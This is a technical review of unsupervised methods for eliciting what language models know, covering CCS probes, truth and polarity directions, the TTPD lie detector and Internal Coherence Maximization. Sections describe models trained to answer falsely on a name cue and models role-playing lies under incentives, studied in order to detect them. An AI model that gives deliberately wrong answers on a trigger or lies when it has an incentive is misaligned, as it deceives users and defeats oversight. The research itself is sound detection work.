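Clustering closes more than half of the gap to the supervised probe in the test with random words. In the test with Alice's opinion, it helps CCS but barely changes the principal-component variant. Few of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral tracked Alice's opinion, even though most were near chance on the reviews. Laurito and colleagues found that the distractions had less effect across their models than the 2023 experiments suggested.

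The method does not correct for the effect of the prompt's wording. The researchers expected this, because the experiment on wording has no separate distraction to remove. They interpret the difference between the last two rows as a change in the knowledge that the model simulates, which their method does not separate from the model's own knowledge.

### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen and colleagues put the distraction in the model's training instead of the prompt. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks, to answer correctly for "Alice" and make mistakes for "Bob". The mistakes are meant to be somewhat plausible. In one task, for instance, the model learns to accept the largest city in a region as its capital.

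A probe trained on correct labels can still identify the correct answers when the model gives wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfect reversal. On hard questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.862 with "Bob" in the prompt, which the model had learned to respond to with false answers, and 0.867 with "Alice".

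CCS has an advantage because its probes rarely followed the model's false outputs. A CCS probe's score on easy questions from "Alice" was a good predictor of its score on hard ones from "Bob", which is useful to someone who can check only the easy questions. Supervised probes scored better on average but less predictably, and in later layers they sometimes tracked what the model was about to output.

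Fitting on all the prompts together removed the advantage. It hurt CCS badly and cut the principal-component variant's recovery of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance from 54% to 36%. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised", and that they are valuable because they tend to find features that don't depend on context.

CCS was also sensitive to phrasing. On Mistral 7B it recovered 67% of the gap when every question followed a single template and none of it when the templates varied. Ending each varied prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised recovery to 52%.

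### A second direction that reverses with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann found that a supervised probe trained only on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that the probe had learned something that merely correlated with truth in its training data. Bürger and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the probe mixes two directions, both related to truth.

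They collected true and false statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, the symbols of elements and the meanings of Spanish words, and negated each one with "not". They then approximated each statement's activations in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, whose sign flips for negated statements, are the vectors that minimize the approximation's squared error.

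| Statement | Truth | Position along t_G | Position along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | + | + |
| Paris is in Italy | false | − | − |
| Paris is not in Italy | true | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | false | − | + |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly the sum of the two directions, because the columns agree in the first two rows. Suppose t_G has length 1, t_P has length L, and they are perpendicular. A true affirmative statement then scores 1 + L² along the sum, while a true negated one scores 1 − L². If the two directions are equally strong, the second score is zero and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If t_P is stronger, the second score is negative, and the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true.

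Several measurements fit this account. With affirmative statements alone, a single principal component explains about 60% of the truth-related variation. Including negated statements makes a second component important, but including statements with "and" or "or" doesn't add a third important one. On topics not used for fitting, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while t_P classified affirmative ones well but got nearly every negated one wrong. Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B showed the same pattern.

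Even after the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it didn't transfer to other topics. The model therefore also has features that track truth within only one subject, and a label-free method fitted on a single subject could easily find one of them.

### The classifier and its scores

Bürger and colleagues turned this into a lie detector called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). They first find t_G from labelled statements, then use logistic regression to find a polarity direction, which separates affirmative from negated statements. Each activation vector becomes two numbers, its positions along t_G and the polarity direction. They multiply the first number by the square root of the statement's length in tokens, because the signal weakens in longer statements. A final logistic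 regression on the two numbers classifies the statement as true or false. It uses the polarity number because affirmative and negated statements have slightly different cut-off points.

A harder test used 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, an estate agent who badly needs a sale is asked about bugs in a house with hidden termites. The model wrote four replies to each version, 208 in total. The first author sorted them by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers.

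| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics not used in training | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Role-played lies and truthful replies | 95% | 79% | 73% |

TTPD does no better than ordinary logistic regression on new topics. Its lead comes from the role-play, where it caught about 90% of the clear lies and logistic regression caught only 57%. Later conference slides on TTPD give 93.8% for this test. The detector may be reacting to the incentive to lie rather than to the lie itself. TTPD correctly classified honest replies given despite an incentive 90% of the time on average, which is encouraging, but there were only six such replies.

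TTPD is a supervised method. Bürger and colleagues train it on statements labelled true or false, and it also requires labels for which statements are negated. Only the CCS column shows results for an unsupervised method, which used each statement and its negation as a contrast pair. TTPD's accuracy is evidence that a usable truth direction exists, but not that consistency alone can find it.

Requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one rules out the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P. In the table above, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have opposite signs along t_G but the same sign along t_P. A probe that followed t_P would give both a high probability, such as 0.9, and its consistency loss would be (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. Requiring rewordings to agree would not rule out t_P if every rewording is affirmative. Negation is therefore a useful training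 signal, although it can't rule out a topic-specific feature or Alice's opinion. It also isn't clear that ending a question with "No", as the original CCS pairs do, affects a model in the same way as putting "not" in a sentence.

### How far truth directions carry over

Later work suggests that the balance between the two directions changes across the network's layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 9%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. The two-dimensional picture may therefore describe a stage of processing rather than a fixed property of the model.

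The formula above fits these measurements well. Where t_P is much stronger, a probe trained on affirmative statements should rank negated statements backwards. In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was indeed close to 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well.

Whether a truth probe generalizes to negated statements also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones about the same facts. The probes generalized on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. They take this as evidence that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the earlier failures came from the models rather than the probes. However, they counted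 any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, and tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so a mixed result is roughly what one would expect.

Bao and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the probes create a truth direction that the model itself lacks. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, four kinds of probe reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. On the trained model, probes fitted to simple statements generalized to question answering, to statements with "and" and, somewhat less well, to statements with "or".

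Researchers still dispute whether truth needs a second dimension. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) derives an axis from pairs of statements that differ only in truth value, using labels only to fix the axis's overall sign. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, this single axis captured all the separation between true and false statements about facts the model had learned. This may not contradict Bürger and colleagues, who also needed only one dimension until they added negated statements.

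Changes of format cause more trouble. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie, and poorly otherwise. In Poulis and colleagues' tests, putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the direction, and probes trained without that question often did badly on prompts that included it. But probes trained with different instructions pointed in similar directions. Asking for a judgement also helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer almost perfectly to simple facts about cities. This fits the earlier result that CCS recovered when every prompt ended with the same question.

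The most serious limit is that probes become less accurate as statements take more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues tested this by keeping the subject fixed and increasing the number of steps. For "exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", probes were nearly perfect when the list had two cities. With five cities, AUROC fell to about 0.75 even for probes trained on five-city lists, and most of the drop came between two cities and three. A probe trained on two-city lists scored about 0.6 on five-city lists. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored about 0.65 on sums with three.

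These were supervised probes, so better unsupervised training would not have helped. The model may not have computed the answer by the time it finished processing the statement, but Poulis and colleagues leave the link to the model's performance for future work. Either way, a probe can only detect an answer the model has already computed. The problems where labels are scarcest, such as checking a long program, take many steps, so a direction that works for statements about the locations of cities may detect little on them.

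## Searching for labels that predict one another

A linear probe can only find information that one layer of a model represents linearly. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues published in June 2025, uses the whole model to find labels that are easy to predict from one another.

Wen and colleagues turn every task into claims that are either true or false. For a maths problem, the claim is a worked solution. For a choice between two responses, it is "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model completes the sentence with "True" or "False".

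### What the score rewards

To score one label, the researchers put all the other labelled examples into the prompt, add the example in question, and read off the probability that the base model gives to its label. They do this for every example and add up the logarithms. The total is the mutual predictability of the set:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and negative when it is lower, so the highest possible total is zero.

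High mutual predictability is harder to achieve than a low CCS loss, which even labels based on letter counts can achieve. A language model shown a hundred such labels would still predict the next one poorly, so their mutual predictability would be low. A property scores well only if the model can learn it from examples. Truth is often such a property, but so are topic, tone and the opinions of a well-known group.

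Since identical labels are also easy to predict, Wen and colleagues subtract the number of contradictions, I(D):

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions, and is usually 50. It is a contradiction to label two solutions to the same maths problem as true if their final answers differ, or to label both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

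### Why the penalty is not enough

Wen and colleagues illustrate their method with the sums 5 + 5 = 8, 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 4 = 7. Including a fourth, 3 + 4 = 9, gives each sum two conflicting answers. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Labelling | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | Contradictions counted | U(D) at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sums true, wrong sums false | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
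| All four sums true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The all-true set contains two contradictions, one on 5 + 5 and one on 3 + 4. The formula counts each contradiction twice, once in each direction, for a total of four. The all-true set still scores almost seven points higher than the correct set, because α multiplies its small advantage in predictability by 50. With these probabilities, the correct set would score higher only if α were below about 18.5.

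Something similar happened in practice. When Wen and colleagues simply maximised U, many contradictions remained, so they added a separate step to repair them.

### The search

Each example can be true or false, so a thousand examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM starts with random labels on a few examples, typically eight, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that share a rule with labelled ones, such as another answer to the same sum, get a much higher chance of selection.
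2. Give it the label that the base model finds more probable, given the current labels.
3. Look for contradictions. For a clashing pair, try every consistent combination of labels and choose the one with the highest total score.
4. Keep the new set if its score is higher than before. If it is lower, keep it with a probability that depends on the size of the drop and on a "temperature" that falls during the search.

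The search starts with only a few labeled examples because, with none, the model has too little context to understand the task. When the search started with the whole dataset labeled, either at random or with the model's own first guesses, it often got stuck in a poor solution.

Suppose the current set marks 5 + 5 = 8 and 3 + 4 = 7 as true, and the search then labels 5 + 5 = 10 as true. The repair step compares keeping 8 and rejecting 10 with rejecting 8 and keeping 10. In the paper's illustration, the first option scores −8.3 and the second −0.3, so the search corrects the old mistake. Without this step, an early error could block every correct label that contradicts it.

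The pseudocode for the repair also requires the new pair of labels to raise the total score. Under this condition, the repair would leave the all-true set unchanged with the invented probabilities above. The paper's illustration compares only consistent options, and a later version of the algorithm drops the condition.

The search takes its falling temperature from simulated annealing, a standard search technique. If a change lowers the score U by d, the search accepts it with probability exp(−d/T). The temperature T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after a thousand steps. This rule applies to most new labels, because adding a label usually lowers U. Each new label adds a term that is zero or negative, so U rises only if the label makes the other labels easier to predict. At α = 50, a label with probability 0.9 that leaves the others unchanged lowers U by 5.3 points. The search would accept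 it 59% of the time at the first step, but less than 2% of the time after a thousand.

On sets of 128 examples, ICM needed two to four iterations per label. Each iteration takes a lot of compute because the score depends on predicting every label from all the others.

### Results on three benchmarks

For GSM8K-verification, Wen and colleagues sampled several solutions to each school maths problem. A solution counted as correct only if its final answer and reasoning were right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the reasoning against the solution steps in the dataset. TruthfulQA already has several candidate answers per question. For Alpaca, the golden label on each test item was the majority vote of four people. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B for the maths and the 70B version for the other two tasks, with 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for each task.

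On the maths and on TruthfulQA, ICM performs as well as training the same models on golden labels. On Alpaca, it does clearly better than training on human preference labels. The Alpaca comparison slightly disadvantages the human labels, because each training example was judged by only one person, which is noisier than the four-person vote used for testing. However, developers can often afford only one judgement per example.

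ICM also beat Llama's official chat models, which were trained extensively on human feedback, though as far as Wen and colleagues know, that training did not directly include the three tasks. On TruthfulQA, the 8B model did moderately worse with ICM than with golden labels, while the 70B model did about equally well with either.

These results seemed "clearly too good to be true" to Wen and colleagues, so they repeated the experiment on other datasets, ran it on files with the labels deleted, and had a co-author reproduce it on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code.

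These checks don't rule out that Llama saw the benchmarks during pretraining. In a later version of the paper, the researchers argue that this is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the base models score close to chance when prompted without examples. This is weak evidence, because ICM is based on the idea that such prompting fails to bring out what a model has learned, which would include memorised answers. They also point out that they changed the format of both benchmarks. This is more reassuring, but a true/false question is still easier if the model has memorised the answer.

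### Which parts of the method matter

Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM's labels help a model only because most of them are right. They made other label sets that were exactly as accurate but had their errors in random places. Llama models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better than those prompted with the other sets.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran a similar test on people's opinions. They had a base model label claims such as "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'". They then put the labelled claims into a chat model's prompt and had it predict the group's answers to new questions. Across six models and four datasets, ICM's labels led to better predictions than equally accurate but less coherent labels in 23 of 24 cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, the paper reports a gap of roughly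 eight points on both of its survey datasets, but its detailed results for the international survey show a gap of 4.7 points (71.7% against 67.0%).

Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence matters more than accuracy, but their result could also be explained by which questions are mislabelled. Random errors fall on easy and difficult questions alike, whereas ICM's errors probably fall mostly on questions where the model is unsure. Marking 3 + 4 = 7 as false is likely to confuse a model more than mislabelling a borderline case, even though both count as one error. A better control would put the same number of errors on borderline questions without making the wrong labels consistent with one another.

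Bad starting labels reduced accuracy surprisingly little. On TruthfulQA with the 8B model, random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting with only wrong labels caused a moderate drop. CCS cannot tell a set of answers from its reverse, but ICM has an advantage here because it uses "True" and "False", words whose meanings the model has already learned. Labels are presumably harder for the model to predict when every true claim in the prompt is marked "False" than when the labels are correct.

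Removing the logical rule lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it meant that the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues came to see the rule mainly as a way to prevent this collapse, and mutual predictability as the main reason the method worked. However, a researcher who had obtained strong results by applying the same idea to probes later commented on Wen and colleagues' forum post that follow-up experiments had left the researcher more sceptical that mutual predictability was "load-bearing".

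### Author gender and poems about the sun

ICM is supposed to be most useful on tasks that people judge badly. Wen and colleagues tested it on one such task, which was to read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and pick the one more likely to be by the man. Five annotators, all native speakers, got 60% right on 100 test pairs. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on golden labels.

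The annotators' answers never broke the logical rule, even though so many were wrong. Human judgements, too, can be consistent without being accurate.

This is good evidence that ICM can bring out an ability that people lack. But the task differs somewhat from the situation that worries safety researchers, because the correct answers were known and the model could have learned the relevant patterns from a great deal of labelled or signed writing. Predicting an author's gender is also a poor test of whether the method would work on a long chain of reasoning that nobody can check.

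Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. As expected, ICM did no better than guessing. They explain that the preference is not salient to the model, which does not associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem.

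In principle, the sun labelling might still have a very high score, because it contains no contradictions and follows a simple rule that a capable model could learn from a few examples. So the failure doesn't necessarily mean that the score favours the model's usual standard of quality. The search may never reach the sun rule, because it starts with random labels and adds whichever label the model already rates as more likely. Either way, ICM returns something the model already treats as relevant to the question, which may not be what the people running it wanted.

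### How a false set of labels can win

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) provides a theory of why methods like ICM work. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by having a model predict the first answer without seeing the others, the second from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, then adding up the logarithms of the probabilities. For an ideal predictor, this sum equals the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, so the most coherent sets are those to which the model assigns the highest probability, and they take the fewest bits to describe.

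ICM's score differs slightly because the model predicts each label from all the others, including later ones. Changing the numbers in Qiu and colleagues' example about sauces shows what can go wrong. Suppose that, according to a model, 2% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and nobody puts it on only one. The other 98% divide evenly among four combinations, including mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips.

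| Answers | Probability of the pair | Each answer, given the other | Mutual predictability, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on both | 2% | 100% | 0 |
| Mustard and ketchup | 24.5% | 50% | −2 |

ICM gives mayonnaise on both a higher score than the other pair, although the model assigns the other pair twelve times the probability. Similarly, few people believe a given conspiracy theory, but someone who accepts one part of it will probably accept the rest.

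The two scores become more similar as the dataset grows, because after enough examples, a few more barely change the model's predictions. But this doesn't remove the problem, because an unlikely set of beliefs is hard to predict at first and becomes easy once the first few labels show which beliefs they are. Over thousands of questions, even a slight advantage in predicting the remaining labels may outweigh the poor predictions on the first few.

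Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining protects against this, since most false but coherent sets of answers conflict with the pretraining data. They accept that the protection has limits, and say it requires the true answers to be more coherent, according to the model, than a typical set of answers sampled from it. That condition seems too weak for ICM, which searches for the highest-scoring set, so the true answers would have to score higher than every alternative. Their main theorem also concerns coherence used alongside some correct labels, while ICM has none.

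Qiu and colleagues also show that coherence can make answers uniform in ways unrelated to truth. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 12 science questions and four emotional ones, and repeatedly regenerated each answer with the other answers as context. Over 2,048 rounds, the science answers took on the style of the emotional ones. One answer about photosynthesis included the words "sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They say they chose the set-up where this effect was clearest, and that two others gave less consistent results.

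### Fine-tuning instead of a long prompt

Basic ICM must fit all the labelled examples into one prompt. About 160 examples from Alpaca fit, but the conversations that Anthropic uses to train its assistants can each be tens of thousands of tokens long. Wen and colleagues therefore developed a version that replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning.

The model first labels the whole dataset, and the algorithm repairs any contradictions. The algorithm then divides the examples at random into groups called folds, keeping examples that could contradict each other in the same fold. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the other folds and uses that copy to relabel the fold. After repairing contradictions again, it merges the new labels and starts another round.

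This approximates the original idea, since each label is now predicted from most of the others instead of all of them. With 6,000 examples, it also reduces the number of models fine-tuned per round from 6,000 to ten, one per fold.

The repair is simpler too. Within each group of related examples, the algorithm keeps the label that the model is most confident about and changes the others to fit. It doesn't calculate U or use a temperature, so the score isn't guaranteed to improve from one round to the next. It also starts from the model's own guesses for the whole dataset, a starting point that often trapped the original search. Relabelling an entire fold at once may help it escape.

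Qiu and colleagues stress that each round of training in this version should start from the original model. If each round continued from the last, the model would keep training on its own output, which usually leads to "model collapse", a progressive loss of quality and variety. However, the published pseudocode appears to carry the newly trained model into the next round.

### Claude assistants trained without preference labels

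In the June 2025 version of the paper, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train an assistant. They took nearly 400,000 comparisons from the data used in training the public Claude 3.5 Haiku and discarded the human labels. ICM used Claude 3 Haiku to label 6,000 of them, with the question "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?". A reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest, and they trained a final reward model on the full set.

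This reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while one trained on the human labels scored 72.2%. The researchers then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, with 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the assistant trained with them.

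Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reward model scored those comparisons, so the 60% reflects one model's preferences rather than new human judgements. Both assistants were far weaker than the public Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the public model's much longer training on much more data. The experiment therefore shows that ICM can replace human labels in a small training run, but not whether its advantage would persist in a full one.

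A later version of the paper repeats the experiment with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet and reports a more modest result. The assistant trained without human labels matches its human-supervised counterpart on average, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

The results for reward models help to explain the change. ICM improved with both model size and data. With 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, its average accuracy on RewardBench was 69% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet, better in both cases than training on 512 human labels. Training on 5,000 human labels was slightly worse than ICM for Claude 3.5 Haiku but better for Claude 4 Sonnet.

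Much of that difference came from two difficult parts of the benchmark, one on chat and one on maths. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on both, but Claude 4 Sonnet reached 66% when trained on 5,000 human labels. With good labels, it apparently learned a distinction that the search had not found.

The evidence is mixed on whether ICM becomes more competitive as models improve. On TruthfulQA, the larger model closed the gap between ICM and golden labels, but on RewardBench the stronger model benefited more from human labels. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are much better than people at the task. The author-gender result supports this, but the human-supervised assistant did better at maths and coding, where labels can be precise.

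### Opinions and moral judgements

Questions about values may have no single correct answer, so a common test is whether a model can predict what a particular group thinks. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked about as well as real survey answers. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on the international survey was 71.7% with ICM's labels, 71.2% with real answers, and 63.9% without examples. On a survey of American political groups, it was 81.9% with ICM's labels and 81.0% with real answers.

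Some failures don't show up in the averages. ICM brought no significant improvement for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell. On three of the four datasets, the smallest model tested, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples.

For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Mahbub and colleagues asked for real answers to the four questions on which ICM was least confident, then ran the search again with those answers fixed. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, compared with only 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. A few human answers may therefore improve accuracy substantially if they are for the questions on which ICM is least confident.

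These figures probably overstate the benefit. Countries chosen for their low scores would tend to improve somewhat on a second run anyway, and the comparison used a single random seed. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that ICM fails for groups that appear rarely in the training data. That may be true of Nigeria, but another of the three countries was Britain, which is common in English text.

ICM can also label moral judgements. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested it on four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a sample from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

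Results on the ETHICS benchmark varied with the kind of moral question. The table compares the accuracy of ICM's labels with that of the base model when given no examples.

| Model | Commonsense morality | Utilitarian comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% → 86% | 52% → 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% → 96% | 49% → 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but their example item suggests a simpler cause, which is that people could reasonably disagree about the answer. The task is to say which of two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother is more pleasant, one in which he giggles throughout or one in which he gets tired enough to nap. The example for commonsense morality is feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, which few people would defend.

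The benchmark's makers also removed items on which annotators disagreed. High accuracy therefore means that ICM recovers widely shared opinions, at least those of the English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain who wrote the scenarios. It is weaker evidence of what Alizadeh and colleagues call "moral reasoning".

They also report that ICM reduces social bias. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities to make statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". Base models gave the wrong answer 11.97% of the time, chat models 9.85%, and ICM 4.1%. But the test measures whether a model affirms each right for each group, so a model that answered "true" to everything would get a perfect score, and ICM is known to drift towards giving every example the same label. To show that the improvement comes from better judgement, the test would also need statements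 that a fair-minded model should reject.

### What people still decide

People still choose ICM's examples, set its logical rules and describe the task. In the assistant experiment, the description was a single question about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so the labels depended on the base model's understanding of those words. This is a serious weakness if that understanding is misaligned.

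Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with a constitution, a written list of principles for the assistant. For each principle, ICM would label which of two responses follows it better, and a reward model trained on those labels would guide reinforcement learning. People would write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended. Alizadeh and colleagues also consider human oversight essential for checking moral judgements after training.

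A written description can supply much that the search can't find by itself. The poem task was impossible because the model was asked only which poem was better. If the instructions had also included the rule that better poems mention the sun, even a small model could probably have labelled the pairs correctly without any human labels.

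## Replications and harder datasets

ICM matched golden labels on several benchmarks, but that alone doesn't show that its slow search was responsible. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the method's components separately on the same datasets. A much simpler procedure that needed much less compute came almost as close to matching golden labels as ICM did.

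The researchers list five things that might make ICM work. Its first few examples may show the model what the task is, even with random labels. Its earlier predictions go back into the prompt and may improve later ones. It may label easy examples before hard ones. It removes contradictions, and it searches for labels that predict one another. They built simple methods from the first four and left out the search.

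They measure success as the share of a gap that a method recovers:

(method − zero-shot) / (golden labels − zero-shot)

If a model scores 50% with no examples and 70% with golden labels, a method that reaches 65% has recovered 75% of the gap. The ranges below are across datasets. "Bootstrapping" means reusing the model's own predictions as examples.

| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
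|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the fine-tuning column, the model sees a few randomly labelled examples in its prompt, labels other examples, and trains on those predictions rather than on the random labels.

### Why random labels help

A few-shot prompt puts some labelled examples before the question. Shrivastava and colleagues marked a random half of the examples "True" and the other half "False". On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought the model's accuracy within a point of few-shot prompting with golden labels. Four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy over zero-shot prompting by about 10 points on the maths task and about 13 on TruthfulQA.

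Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so something else in the prompt must produce the gain. The researchers' explanation is that the examples make the task's concepts and format more salient. A passage that breaks off at "I think this claim is" could continue in many ways, but a few examples make it clear that the task is to judge claims and that the next word is "True" or "False". Format can't explain the whole gain, because the test compares only the probabilities of those two words and doesn't penalise a model for preferring a third. The examples must also improve the comparison between the two.

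A trailing space made the original prompts less effective. Llama usually encodes a word and the space before it as one token, so when a prompt already ends in a space, the model tends to continue with a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, it continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot prompting a little and random few-shot prompting more. Shrivastava and colleagues' comparison may understate ICM's performance because they took their ICM figures from Wen and colleagues' paper, which used the old format.

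In this replication, zero-shot accuracy on the author-gender task was about 75%, compared with the 65% or so that Wen and colleagues reported, and golden labels reached about 78%. The researchers aren't sure why zero-shot accuracy was higher, but suspect the prompt format. On these figures, ICM had only about three points to gain. Without any elicitation method, the model also beat the human annotators, who scored 60%. The task still shows that a model can have an ability that people lack, but it is much weaker evidence that ICM elicits that ability. Random examples lowered accuracy on this task, although one round of bootstrapping matched golden labels.

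### Reusing predictions and removing contradictions

Random labels only go so far. On the maths task they levelled off at about 61%, while golden labels kept improving accuracy up to about 68% with 16 examples. Bootstrapping closes much of that gap in three steps:

1. The model labels some training examples with no examples in its prompt.
2. It labels a new batch with eight of those predictions in the prompt, half of them "True" and half "False".
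3. It answers the test questions with 128 of the second batch's predictions in the prompt.

Better examples improve the model's predictions, which then serve as examples for the next round. Further rounds added one or two points at most. The researchers also tried keeping only the model's most confident predictions, to imitate a search that starts with easy questions. This helped on TruthfulQA in the first round but made little difference after the second.

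Removing contradictions also helped. For each maths problem, the researchers found the solution that the model rated most likely to be correct. If the model favoured "True" for that solution, they marked it and any others with the same final answer as true, and the rest as false.

This can help a lot when a model tends to agree with whatever it reads. Suppose such a model gives "A is better than B" a probability of 0.9 and "B is better than A" a probability of 0.8. Taken separately, both claims would be labelled "True". The rule keeps the first and rejects the second, so it uses the model's slight preference for A and discards its habit of agreeing. Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions corrected in this way, without bootstrapping, almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels on Alpaca and the maths task, but not on TruthfulQA.

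### Whether the search is needed

None of these simple methods calculates mutual predictability. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that bootstrapping may still increase it, because the model takes earlier labels into account when it chooses each new one. Their experiments therefore show that an explicit search adds little on these benchmarks, though it may still matter whether the labels fit together.

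Qiu and colleagues' theory gives each complete set of answers a probability proportional to 2^(βχ), where χ is the set's coherence in bits and β controls how strongly coherence counts. When β is very large, nearly all the probability falls on the most coherent set. When β is 1, each set has the probability that the model assigns to it, and they show that simple bootstrapping approximates coherence optimisation near that value. In theory, bootstrapping should therefore be less prone than a search for the most coherent set to settle on unlikely answers that happen to fit together well.

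Wen and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. In the revised version of their paper, they still credit mutual predictability with most of ICM's success and argue that it probably enforces subtler relationships than any simple rule could. Their test with equally accurate but randomly perturbed labels partly supports their view. But bootstrapped labels also depend on one another, so the test doesn't show that ICM is better than bootstrapping. An appendix compares ICM with CCS and with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but not with bootstrapping.

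A commenter on Wen and colleagues' forum post, who was replicating the project, also came to doubt the importance of the search. The commenter found that consistency mattered much more, as did words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" that specify what the model should judge. Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a probe based on mutual predictability, which had looked impressive in earlier experiments, and found that it did about as well as CCS. They suggest that both methods work by finding a direction that separates the two groups by a wide margin.

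### Running the published code

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the original ICM code, using settings they had confirmed with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

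Stopping each run at its peak would have given a respectable result, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. The researchers therefore chose not to report the best point of each run, which seems right for a method that is supposed to work without labels.

ICM has worked for other teams, including Alizadeh and colleagues, who had no part in the original work. Mahbub and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the ICM paper, repeated each search from several random starting points and kept the labelling with the highest score. This might protect against an occasional collapse. They also warn that several of the search's settings may need tuning for each dataset, which is difficult for an unsupervised method because tuning normally requires some labels.

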